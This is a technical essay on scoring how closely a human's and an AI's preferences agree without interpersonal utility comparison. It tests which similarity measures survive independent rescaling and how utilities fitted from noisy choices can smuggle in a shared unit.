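# Measuring Preference Alignment Between Humans and AI Without Interpersonal Utility Comparison

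## Utility numbers and what comparing them between two parties requires

A utility function represents one agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, which can be anything from a dessert to a state of the world. Between two gambles over outcomes, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected number. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, also use utility functions to describe what an AI pursues. An obvious next step is to write one function for a human and another for an AI, then calculate how closely the two agree.

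The zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary. Economists have argued since at least the 1930s over whether anyone can compare one person's utility with another's, and a formula that sets a human's utility numbers beside an AI's seems to make that comparison. Similarity between one human and one AI can be measured without it, but combining several people's scores or trading one party's interests against another's cannot be done without it. Both claims need testing, because many natural-looking similarity formulas fail to do this, and economists have proposed ways of adding up people's preferences that seem to need no comparison.

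### From gambles to numbers

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent chooses among gambles as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles. If it prefers x to y and y to z, it must also prefer x to z, and some mixture of x and z must be exactly as good to it as y. And if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion must not change that preference.

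An agent's utility numbers can be worked out from its choices between gambles. *Utility function*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent that likes chocolate ice cream best, vanilla next, and no ice cream least. We can assign 0 to no ice cream and 8 to chocolate, though any two numbers would do if the better outcome gets the larger one. The agent then chooses between vanilla for certain and a gamble that gives chocolate with probability p and no ice cream otherwise. It takes the vanilla when p is 50% and the gamble when p is 70%, so it must be indifferent at some probability in between. If further offers show that this probability is 62.5%, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.625 × 8 = 5, so vanilla must also get 5.

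Setting chocolate's utility at exactly 8 requires knowing the exact point of indifference. Arbital points out that an observer who knew only the choices at 50% and 70% could use 8.1 instead and predict the same behaviour. A finite list of choices confines the utilities to a range, and more choices shrink that range.

How much freedom remains once every indifference point is known? Write p(x) for the probability at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble on its best outcome (with probability p(x)) and its worst. Any function v that represents the agent must give both sides of that indifference the same value:

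v(x) = v(worst) + p(x) × [v(best) − v(worst)]

The agent's choices determine every p(x). Whoever writes the function down can pick any values for v(worst) and v(best), as long as v(best) is larger. Two functions for the same agent can therefore differ only by a positive affine transformation, meaning that one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Conversely, replacing u by k·u + t, with k positive, turns every expected utility E into k·E + t, which preserves the order of all gambles.

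Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but a thermometer marked in either measures the same temperatures.

### What the numbers mean for one agent

Doubling the ice cream utilities 0, 5 and 8 and adding 3 gives 3, 13 and 19, and the agent's behaviour stays the same. The step from vanilla to chocolate was 3/5 of the step from nothing to vanilla on the old scale, and it is 6/10, the same ratio, on the new one. This ratio of differences is a fact about the agent, because subtracting one utility from another removes the added constant t, and dividing one difference by another cancels the multiplier k.

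Changing the scale does not preserve ratios of the utilities themselves. Chocolate was 1.6 times vanilla on the old scale and is about 1.46 times vanilla on the new one, so "1.6 times as good" reflects only the choice of scale. The sign of a utility also depends on the scale, and there is no fact about how much utility an agent has collected over its life, since doubling the function would double the total.

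The agent in the example wants chocolate, and the utility number records how it trades chocolate off against other things. Utility is not itself something the agent wants more of. Nor does the agent need to contain a utility function. This is convenient for AI systems, because an observer can fit a function to a system's choices without first finding one in its workings, although the function is then only as good as the fit.

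The ratios above come from gambles, and economists dispute whether an agent's attitude to gambles also reveals the strength of its preference for one sure thing over another. Someone may refuse a risky bet because they dislike risk, without feeling strongly about the prizes. For comparing a human with an AI, reading the ratios as attitudes to gambles is enough for most purposes, since much of what people want to know about an AI is which risks it would take.

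### Comparisons of level and of unit

More kinds of statement about utility are possible with two agents than with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* clearly distinguishes them in its definitions. Here, u is the first party's utility function and w is the second's.

In a comparison of level, the first party is judged at least as well off under outcome x as the second is under outcome y, or u(x) ≥ w(y). A comparison of unit relates a change for one party to a change for the other. For example, the first party's gain from switching from y₁ to x₁ might be three times the second party's gain from switching from y₂ to x₂, so that [u(x₁) − u(y₁)] / [w(x₂) − w(y₂)] = 3. "Interpersonal comparison" here covers claims of either kind, including those where one party is an AI. The encyclopedia also lists comparisons with zero, which classify a party's welfare as positive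 or negative. These require a meaningful zero, such as the point below which a life is bad for the person living it, and preferences over gambles do not supply one.

Utility numbers do not provide a way to compare levels or units of utility between a human and an AI. Multiplying the AI's utility function by 1,000 makes the AI appear to gain more than the human from almost anything, but does not change its choices.

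The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) gave the classic objection to comparing utility between people. He was attacking the argument that moving income from rich to poor raises total utility because extra income matters less to people the more they already have. Robbins denied that this pattern within one person's life shows that a pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. If two observers disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask or watch what the person does. Neither method helps if they disagree about whether one man gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than another gets from £2,000. Each man may claim the greater satisfaction, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins added that examining their blood would not measure their satisfaction either.

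Robbins accepted that people make these comparisons all the time, and was content for tax policy to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. But Robbins objected to presenting such a convention, which involves a value judgement, as a scientific finding. Philosophers and economists have since defended interpersonal comparison on several grounds, but each defence relies on a premise that choices alone do not provide.

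On the same pages, Robbins accepts that an economist can compare the order in which one individual prefers a series of alternatives with the order in which another does. The theory of exchange depends on this comparison. A customer and a baker trade because they rank a loaf and sixpence differently, and nobody has to ask which of them gets more satisfaction from the sale. Comparing a human's ranking with an AI's is the same operation, so Robbins's objection doesn't apply to a score that uses only rankings. A score that also uses the sizes of differences is harder to reconcile with his position, because he objected to comparing the magnitudes that supposedly lie behind the rankings.

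### Sen's classes of information

The economist Amartya Sen made this dispute more precise in *On Weights and Measures* (1977). He showed that a condition on welfare judgements can work as a ban on a type of information, so that the judgement must stay the same when that information changes. Assuming that utilities are not comparable then means requiring the judgement to stay the same under every rescaling that would change the comparison. Each assumption corresponds to a set of permitted transformations, and a statement about the parties is meaningful if none of those transformations can change whether it is true.

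| Class of information | What may happen to the utilities | What becomes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | Each party's function passes through any increasing function, different for each party | Each party's order of the outcomes |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | Each party's function gets its own positive multiplier and its own constant | Also ratios of differences within a party |
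| Cardinal, unit comparable | All parties share one multiplier, but each has its own constant | Also whose gain is larger, and by how much |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | All parties share one multiplier and one constant | Also who is better off |

"Ordinal" means that only the order counts, and "cardinal" that the relative sizes of differences count too. Another class allows the same increasing transformation to be applied to every party's utility function, so we can compare who is better off but not whose gain is larger. Yet another fixes the zero as well as the common unit, so it is meaningful to say that one person's welfare is twice another's.

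Each row of the table permits fewer transformations than the row above it. A formula that gives the same answer under every transformation in the top row will therefore do so in the other rows too. A formula that works only in the third row depends on a shared unit, which has to be justified. Preferences over gambles, taken separately for a human and an AI, justify the second row but not the rows below it.

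The name of that second row is slightly misleading, which matters for whether an alignment score can include strength of preference. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, observes that ratios of utility differences stay constant when each party's function is rescaled, so anyone can compare them across parties without assuming that the parties' utilities are comparable. Suppose that for a second ice cream eater, the step from vanilla to chocolate is a fifth of the step from nothing to vanilla. The first agent's ratio was three fifths, so chocolate adds relatively more for the first agent, however anyone rescales either function. It is still unclear, as it was for Robbins, whether the first agent gets more out of a scoop of chocolate than the second does.

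Baccelli counts this as a genuine interpersonal comparison of welfare, obtained from measurability alone. On that usage, a score that compares strengths of preference involves an interpersonal comparison but requires no extra assumption. If the term covers only claims about levels and units, as it does here, the score involves no such comparison. The disagreement is about terminology, since the formulas are the same on both usages. Whether such ratios should matter ethically is a separate question on either usage.

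### Three things an alignment score might measure

People ask for "an alignment score" when they want quite different things, and the different things need different rows of the table.

Whether a human and an AI have similar preferences depends on the shapes of their utility functions. Measuring this similarity requires a formula that uses only information about each party separately, either how that party ranks the outcomes or the ratios of differences between that party's utilities.

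Another question is how much the human would lose if the AI did the choosing. We use the AI's utilities only to predict its choice and measure the loss on the human's scale, so this requires no comparison between the two parties. The unit is still arbitrary. If the AI serves vanilla when the human from the ice cream example could have had chocolate, the loss is 3 on one scale and 6 on the other, so it is meaningful only as a share of some other difference on the same human's scale. The loss can be large even when the AI shares nearly all of the person's preferences, if their one disagreement concerns a disaster the AI can bring about, and there may be no loss despite very different preferences if the two agree on the options the AI actually faces.

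The remaining use of a score is to decide how to trade off the interests of several parties. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) call an autonomous agent aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximize expected social welfare, with future welfare discounted. They compute social welfare from the utilities of everyone in the society, and the formula they may use depends on the class of information. Given their other conditions on the rule, the formula must be the sum of people's utilities under unit comparability, and the utility of either the worst-off or the best-off person if only levels are comparable. Full comparability permits all three. In the two non-comparable classes, no formula satisfies the conditions, by Arrow's impossibility theorem and its extension to cardinal utilities.

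The same policy could count as aligned under the sum of utilities and misaligned under the minimum if it greatly benefits most people but slightly harms the worst-off. Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat the choice of class as a philosophical question outside their scope, which is reasonable for a mathematical paper, but anyone who wants to use the resulting number has to settle it first. Refusing to make interpersonal comparisons also limits what a theory can conclude. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen said that earlier theory had avoided a difficult philosophical issue this way and therefore could not reach any interesting conclusion about inequality.

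### One human and two AIs

A single example is enough to try out the formulas on. There are five outcomes, a to e, and a is a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Human | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (catastrophe) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| b | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| d | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| e | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The human finds every outcome except the catastrophe tolerable, and the human's utility gap between a and b is more than twice the gap between b and e. Given a choice between b for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of e and a 40% chance of a, the human takes b because the gamble has an expected utility of only 6.

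AI A also ranks the catastrophe last. It ranks the other four outcomes in the opposite order from the human, so its favourite is b, the human's least favourite of the four. AI B has the human's numbers for c, d and e, but the numbers for a and b are swapped. It would choose the catastrophe for certain over a gamble with a 60% chance of e and a 40% chance of b.

All three columns run from 0 to 10 only to make them easy to read. Multiplying AI B's column by 100 and subtracting 50 gives 650, −50, 750, 850, 950, which describes the same AI. So we can't infer from the two 7s in the table that AI B is as well off under the catastrophe as the human is under b. That inference compares levels of utility, which change when a column is rescaled. On every permitted scale, AI B places the catastrophe 70% of the way up from its worst outcome to its best, and the human places it at the very bottom.

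## Which agreement scores survive independent rescaling

An agreement score takes the human's utility function and the AI's and returns one number. Since the zero and unit of each function are arbitrary, a score that measures something about the two parties' preferences must stay the same when someone picks a different zero and unit for either of them. This gives a simple test:

1. Calculate the score from the two utility functions as they stand.
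2. Multiply the human's utilities by a positive number and add a constant. Do the same to the AI's utilities, with a different number and a different constant.
3. Calculate the score again. If it has changed, the score fails.
4. If it hasn't changed, put k·u + t in place of u and l·w + s in place of w in the formula, and check that k, l, t and s all cancel.

The last step is needed because a few trials can expose a bad score but can't show that a score survives every rescaling.

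### Running the test

In the example, the human's utilities for outcomes a to e are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and AI A's are 0, 10, 9, 8 and 7. The table gives each score for these numbers, then with A's numbers doubled, and then with 10 subtracted from each of A's original numbers. The human's numbers stay fixed.

| Score | Original numbers | A doubled | A minus 10 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 4 | 66.8 | 104 | No |
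| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.31 | No |
| Coefficient of additivity | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | No |
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Kendall's tau | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Same top choice? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gap between the parties' ratios [u(e) − u(b)] / [u(b) − u(a)] | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Yes |

Mean squared difference does not survive independent rescaling, which can change which AI looks closer to the human. It is 4 for AI A and 19.6 for AI B on the original numbers, so A seems much closer. Doubling A's numbers raises its score to 66.8 and makes B seem closer, although A would still make exactly the same choices.

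In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection about reward functions, which developers use to train AI systems by scoring each step they take. Multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves it far from the original in squared distance, yet both functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. Squared distance can also understate a difference, because a reward function multiplied by a tiny number is very close to its own negative, which reverses the ranking.

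Cosine similarity is Σuw / √(Σu² · Σw²), where each sum runs over the outcomes. Multiplying u by k multiplies both the top and the bottom by k, so changing the unit doesn't affect the score. Moving the zero point does, and in the table it turns near-perfect agreement into disagreement. The coefficient of additivity, which is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances, stays the same when the zero point moves but not when the unit changes.

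Zegers and ten Berge (1983), in *Association Measures for Metric Scales*, derived both coefficients, and Pearson's, from one recipe. If a variable's zero is arbitrary, subtract its mean. If its unit is arbitrary, divide by whatever makes its average square equal to 1. Then, writing U and W for the results and E for an average over outcomes, calculate

1 − E(U − W)² / [E(U²) + E(W²)]

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we apply variance normalization, which gives each party's utilities mean 0 and variance 1. Each party's average squared utility is then 1, so the Pearson correlation between the two parties' utilities equals 1 minus half their mean squared difference.

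### What the surviving scores have in common

Normalizing first always works, and every score that passes the test is equivalent to one that normalizes first. To see why, write N(u) for the range-normalized version of u, with the party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1:

N(u)(x) = [u(x) − min u] / [max u − min u]

Suppose a score depends only on N(u) and N(w). Replacing u with k·u + t multiplies the numerator and denominator of N(u) by k, and t drops out of both. N(u) stays the same, so the score does too.

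Now suppose instead that a score S passes the test. N(u) is itself a positive affine transformation of u, with multiplier 1/(max u − min u), and N(w) is one of w. A score that passes can't change under these transformations, so S(u, w) = S(N(u), N(w)). Its value therefore depends only on the two normalized functions. The same argument works for variance normalization, or for any other rule that picks one representative from all the functions describing the same preferences. (A party that is indifferent between all outcomes has no range to divide by. We can give it 0 everywhere, though some scores, including Pearson's, are then undefined.)

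Range normalization doesn't compare utility between people, even though it gives both parties a 1 for their best outcome. The normalized number is p(x), the indifference probability that comes from the party's own choices between gambles. We can therefore compare AI B's 0.7 for the catastrophe with the human's 0 without claiming that either party is better off. Adding the two numbers to decide what should happen would require an interpersonal comparison.

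### Passing the test is not enough

A score that gives 1 to every pair of parties survives independent rescaling. So does the squared Pearson correlation, which is 1 even when the AI's preferences are exactly the reverse of the human's.

Sensible scores also differ, because there are many ways to normalize. Take cosine similarity again, and fix its arbitrary zero by measuring each party's utilities from a chosen point:

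| Zero point for each party | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| The party's own mean (Pearson) | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| The party's own best outcome | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| The catastrophe | 0.97 | 0.05 |

All three versions pass. Each scores A as closer to the human than B, but depending on the version, B is either fairly similar to the human or hardly similar at all.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood deliberately leave this choice open in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They study people who delegate decisions to AI agents, and they require any measure of alignment between a person and an agent to stay the same when either party's utility numbers change but their preferences don't. Their score is 1 minus half the distance between the two utility functions after each has been shifted and scaled. The user picks the shift and the measure of distance, within some mathematical limits. In their experiments,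 they subtract the mean and use Euclidean distance, which makes the score an increasing function of the Pearson correlation r, 1 − √((1 − r)/2). In the running example, the score is 0.72 for A and 0.38 for B.

They also want a score to reach its maximum only if the two parties have identical preferences. This requirement excludes some scores that pass the rescaling test. Top-choice agreement, for example, reaches its maximum whenever two parties share a favourite, even if they disagree about everything else.

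Scores that survive independent rescaling can differ widely in how well they track regret, the loss from optimizing the wrong reward function. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances between reward functions this way on randomly generated decision problems. One version of EPIC, an earlier distance, had a correlation with regret of 0.778. Another version removed irrelevant differences in the same way but normalized and measured distance differently, and its correlation was 0.052. Changing the zero or unit of a reward function affects neither version, so both pass the rescaling test.

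### Judging outcomes two at a time

Many people would also like a score's result for two outcomes to depend only on how the parties value those two, so that adding a sixth outcome to the list would not change any existing result. Such a score computes a result for each pair of outcomes x and y from the four numbers u(x), u(y), w(x) and w(y), then combines the results.

If each verdict also has to survive rescaling, it can use only the order of the outcomes. Suppose that u(x) is greater than u(y), and take any other two numbers p and q with p greater than q. Set

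k = (p − q) / [u(x) − u(y)] and t = p − k·u(x)

Both differences are positive, so k is positive. Then k·u(x) + t = p and k·u(y) + t = q, so a permitted rescaling turns the party's utilities for x and y into p and q. These could be any two numbers in the same order as u(x) and u(y), and the verdict must be the same for all of them, so it can depend only on which outcome the party prefers. The same holds for the other party, and if a party's utilities for x and y are equal, rescaling keeps them equal.

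In the running example, the human's utilities are 7 for b and 0 for the catastrophe. Dividing by 7 and adding 8 turns them into 9 and 8, which are the human's utilities for d and c. So if we look at only one pair at a time, we can't distinguish avoiding a catastrophe from getting a slightly better version of something tolerable. To measure strength of preference, we need a third outcome so that we can compare one gap with another.

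Economists know this result from social choice, where the aim is to rank outcomes for a group. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who credit the observation to Sen, show that under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same pair-by-pair requirement, cardinal utilities without interpersonal comparison carry no more usable information than rankings. This is why Arrow's impossibility theorem extends to such utilities.

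d'Aspremont and Gevers add that judging outcomes in larger sets, such as threes, doesn't help as long as the sets are smaller than the full list. Their proof relies on the output being a ranking, so that verdicts on overlapping sets must fit together. An agreement score doesn't have to output a ranking, and a score that goes through outcomes three at a time can use ratios of differences and still pass the rescaling test.

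The result doesn't apply to Pearson correlation, which doesn't satisfy independence. Each outcome's contribution depends on the mean and variance over all the outcomes, so the choice of outcomes matters. If we delete the catastrophe from the list, AI A's correlation with the human falls from 0.84 to −1.

### Kendall, Spearman and Kemeny

The best-known score built from pairs is Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. With n outcomes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Count the pairs that both parties put in the same order (C) and those that they put in opposite orders (D). Then

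τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Of the ten pairs in the example, AI A agrees with the human on the four that include the catastrophe and disagrees on the other six, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. AI B disagrees only about a and b, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Some authors define tau differently. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, define it as the share of pairs on which two rankings agree, which runs from 0 to 1. On their definition A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.9. A reader who sees a tau of 0.4 needs to know which definition the author used, because under the more common one it means that 70% of pairs agree.

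Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the parties' ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between the ranks the two parties give an outcome. A scores 0 and B scores 0.9. Squaring the differences makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones. An outcome's rank depends on all the others, so Spearman's correlation doesn't treat each pair of outcomes separately, but it still uses only their order.

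Both scores stay the same under any increasing function of the utilities, a much broader class of changes than rescaling. In the example, squaring the human's and A's utilities leaves Kendall at −0.2 but lowers Pearson from 0.84 to 0.50. This drop is not a flaw in Pearson, because squaring an agent's utilities changes which gambles it would accept.

Is there a reason to count disagreeing pairs, rather than measure the distance between rankings some other way? In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny gave one by listing conditions that only a single distance satisfies. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, show that four of his five conditions are enough:

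- The function is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, is zero only for identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and can't be shortened by a detour.
- If one ranking lies between two others, the distances to it add up to the distance between them.
- Renaming the outcomes changes nothing.
- The smallest distance between two different rankings is 1.

The core of the proof is a comparison of two ways to reverse three neighbouring outcomes, ranked x, y, z, by swapping neighbours. We can swap the upper two, then the lower two, then the upper two again, or we can swap lower, upper, lower. Every intermediate ranking lies between the start and the finish, so both routes must add up to the same distance. The first route has two upper swaps and one lower, and the second has two lower and one upper, so an upper swap and a lower swap must add the same distance. Repeating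 this down the ranking shows that every swap of neighbours adds the same distance, so the total distance is the number of swaps multiplied by a constant.

These conditions matter to anyone worried about catastrophes, because together they make a swap between a disaster and a tolerable outcome at the bottom of the ranking count exactly as much as a swap between two good outcomes. Can and Storcken describe an alternative that drops the condition about renaming and counts pairs involving one chosen outcome twice. It would also pass the rescaling test. In the running example, though, double weight isn't enough to make A come out closer to the human than B. The pair on which B disagrees with the human would have to count more than six times as much as an ordinary pair. We can't tell from the rankings whether six is too many or too few, so whoever designs the score has to choose the weight.

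### Ties

Kemeny's distance also covers ties. A pair that the two parties rank in opposite orders adds 2, and a pair that only one party ranks, while the other is indifferent, adds 1. An AI that puts the catastrophe last and is indifferent among the other four outcomes is at distance 6 from the human, compared with 12 for AI A and 2 for AI B.

For Kendall's tau, the simplest approach is to count a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement, which gives the indifferent AI 4/10 = 0.4. A common variant called tau-b divides instead by the geometric mean of the numbers of pairs that each party leaves untied, which here is √(10 × 4), or about 6.3, so the score rises to 0.63. The simple version lowers the score for every preference the AI doesn't share, while tau-b lowers the score less for indifference. When both parties are indifferent about the same pair, Kemeny's distance counts this as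 full agreement, but the simple version of tau adds nothing to the score.

Ties can also make a score fail the rescaling test when it would otherwise pass. Utilities estimated from data are almost never exactly equal, so an analyst might treat two outcomes as tied if their utilities differ by less than 0.5. Multiplying one party's utilities by 10 would break some of these ties and change the score. Setting the threshold at, say, 5% of each party's range avoids the problem.

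### Similarity within a group

Ranking scores extend easily from two parties to many. One method calculates the share of outcome pairs that two members of a group rank the same way, then averages this share over every two members. Another takes the margin between the number of members who prefer one outcome in a pair and the number who prefer the other, divides it by the size of the group, and averages over all pairs of outcomes. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz worked out which conditions lead to each approach. A measure must be a weighted sum that depends only on the margins if it treats all members alike, treats all outcomes alike, and meets two conditions on how it responds when someone swaps two neighbouring outcomes.

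They also found a flaw in the simple average over members. Suppose two people share a ranking and a third has the reverse. The average agreement between members is 1/3. If an identical trio joins them, the average rises to 7/15, although the mix of opinions is the same. Their corrected version averages the squares of the relative margins and gives 1/9 for both groups.

These measures pass the rescaling test, since they use only order. This complicates the claim that nobody can combine several people's scores without interpersonal comparison, because averaging tau over many people does combine scores. The average describes how far the rankings coincide. It doesn't rank the outcomes for the group, and the designer imposes its equal weighting of members. It also doesn't distinguish a group spread evenly over all possible rankings from a group split into two opposed halves, since both get the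 lowest possible value, as Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz point out.

### When surviving scores disagree

For the human and the two AIs, the scores that pass the test divide into two camps.

| Score | AI A | AI B | Closer to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| Same top choice? | No | Yes | B |
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.22 | A |
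| Gap between ratios (smaller is closer) | 0.73 | 1.86 | A |

The catastrophe explains the reversal. To calculate Pearson, we subtract each party's mean, which is 6.8 for all three, multiply the results for each outcome, and add up the products. The total for the human and A is 52.8, and 46.24 of it comes from the catastrophe, which both place far below everything else. Their opposite orderings of b, c, d and e involve small differences and barely affect the sum. Kendall gives each of the six pairwise disagreements among those outcomes the same weight as an agreement about the catastrophe, so disagreements outnumber agreements six to four.

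Rescaling can't settle which score is right, because both correctly describe the same preferences. If the AI only chooses between two certain outcomes, and every pair is equally likely to come up, Kendall is the better guide, because B would choose as the human would in nine cases out of ten, and A in four. With risky choices, A can be the closer match. Given a choice between b for certain and the earlier gamble (60% e, 40% the catastrophe), A and the human take b, but B takes the gamble.

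Even a perfect Kendall score does not show whether the AI and the human agree about such gambles. An AI with utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 for the five outcomes ranks them exactly as the human does, so its tau is 1. It would still take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 6 on the AI's scale, compared with 1 for b.

Pearson correlation requires more information than a comparison of rankings. Ranking five outcomes takes at most ten choices between pairs of guaranteed outcomes from each party. Pearson also requires the points at which each party is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble, and an error in the human's or the AI's figure for the catastrophe would distort the whole score.

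## Recovering human and AI utilities from choices

Calculating an agreement score requires estimating both parties' utilities from their choices, which are noisy. A person who prefers x to y may sometimes pick y, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. Statistical models estimate utilities from how often each option is chosen, but the unit of those utilities depends on how noisy the agent's choices are. This can introduce an interpersonal comparison into a score that seemed to avoid one.

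### From choice frequencies to utilities

The most common formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every outcome a score s, and the probability that the agent picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(x) − s(y)]))

Two options with equal scores are each chosen 50% of the time. The higher-scoring option is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 4. If one option is chosen over another with probability P, the gap between their scores is the log-odds, ln[P / (1 − P)]. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that, under this model, the log-odds for x over y and for y over z add up to the log-odds for x over z. If someone picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 make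 a gap of 2, so the model is wrong about them unless they pick x over z 88% of the time.

R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model covers menus of any size. Each outcome x has a positive value v(x), and the probability of choosing x from a menu is v(x) divided by the sum of the values of all outcomes on the menu. For a menu of two, setting v = exp(s) gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

Louis Thurstone, another psychologist, had started from the noise itself in 1927. In his model an outcome's utility varies from moment to moment around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

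P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

An analyst fits any of these models by searching for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. AI developers do this when they train a reward model on people's choices between two answers. They usually pool choices from many raters, which makes disagreement between raters look like noise.

The choice of formula affects the estimated strength of preference. Under Bradley-Terry, the utility gap behind a 98% choice is 4 times the gap behind a 73% choice. Under Thurstone's model with equal variances, it is 3.4 times. Both formulas put the outcomes in the same order, so a score based on rankings is unaffected, but a score based on strength depends partly on an assumption about the shape of the noise. Fitted gaps can also differ from those that von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would give. Choice frequencies between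 certain outcomes give the same ratios as the gambles only if the chance of a mistake depends on the utility gap alone.

### Scale and decisiveness

We can split a Bradley-Terry score into a utility u and a decisiveness β, which is higher when the agent makes fewer slips:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

Multiplying u by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves every choice probability the same. Choices therefore identify the product β·u, but not β or u separately. In Thurstone's model, multiplying every μ and every σ by the same positive number also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

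Suppose the fitted scores for x, y and z are 3, 2 and 0 for a human and 12, 8 and 0 for an AI.

| Choice | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 73% | 98% |
| y over z | 88% | 99.97% |
| x over z | 95% | 99.999% |

The AI's fitted scores are exactly four times the human's, so their Pearson correlation is 1. A measure based on choice probabilities shows disagreement, with an average difference of 14 percentage points. Counting matching choices rates the AI as closer to the human than an exact copy of the human would be. If each party chooses once between x and y, the human and the AI pick the same outcome 72% of the time, while the human and the copy would match only 61% of the time.

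The differences in probability are real and worth reporting for predicting behaviour, but they don't show that the parties want different things. The AI could have the human's preferences and make fewer slips, or it could be just as prone to slips and have preferences four times as strong. The table doesn't favour either reading, and the second compares units of utility between the two parties. Subtracting the human's raw fitted scores from the AI's implicitly assumes the second reading, because it treats choice noise as a unit that both parties share.

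The problem is easy to reproduce with language models. A model picks its answer at random from the possible ones, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely answer. For a one-letter answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 multiplies all the log-odds by four, so the "human" and the "AI" in the table could be the same model at two temperatures.

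Gambles can avoid this problem. In the running example, the human's utilities for the catastrophe, b and e are 0, 7 and 10. Suppose the human chooses between b for certain and a gamble that gives e with probability p and the catastrophe otherwise. The log-odds of taking the gamble are β(10p − 7), so the human is equally likely to choose either option at p = 0.7, whatever β is. This switching point is the range-normalized utility of b. Decisiveness, β, affects only how sharply the human switches from one option to the other as p changes.

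Gambles also work better than simple choice frequencies for outcomes that an agent almost never picks. If someone avoids the catastrophe in 20 choices out of 20, the true log-odds could be anything from about 1.8 upwards, because a person who would avoid it only 86% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of producing that record. Errors in estimating such extreme probabilities also affect predictions for other pairs. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, i beats k 99% of the time in the data and k beats j 2% of the time. If training raises the first figure to 99.99%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that i beats j about 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 0.96). If training lowers it to 98.01%, the prediction is 50%. These errors matter in the running example because Pearson correlation there depends mostly on the catastrophe, the outcome that simple choice frequencies measure worst.

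### Just-noticeable differences as a common unit

Some economists have proposed using choice noise as a common unit. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring utility in just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, revive his proposal and argue that, with this unit, consumers' choices alone are enough to compare one person's gain with another's.

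The model builds on Luce's observation that a coffee drinker can't tell a cup with n grains of sugar from one with n + 1, whatever n is, but still cares how much sugar is in the cup. It includes a threshold δ, and a person strictly prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ. Psychologists typically set the threshold at the difference that people detect 75% of the time. Replacing u and δ with a·u and a·δ, for any positive a, describes the same choices, so we can set everyone's δ to 1 and measure each person's utility in just-noticeable differences.

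In the Bradley-Terry model, an option chosen 75% of the time has log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. Measured in steps of this size, x is better than y by 0.9 steps for the human in the table and by 3.6 for the AI. The proposal makes utility differences comparable but not levels, which is unit comparability in Sen's classification.

Argenziano and Gilboa add an axiom called Consistency to get from step counts to social preferences. When only one person's goods change, society must prefer the change exactly when that person does. Society's utility must then rise by one noticeable step whenever any individual's does, however much everyone else has, so it must be the sum of everyone's u/δ. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already derived the same sum from a different assumption. In *Bentham or Bergson?*, Ng (1975) assumed that society should prefer x to y if at least half the population strictly prefers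 x and nobody prefers y. As Ng (1990) explains, society must then be indifferent if half the people gain slightly too little to notice and the other half lose slightly too little to notice, so one person's step must count exactly as much as another's.

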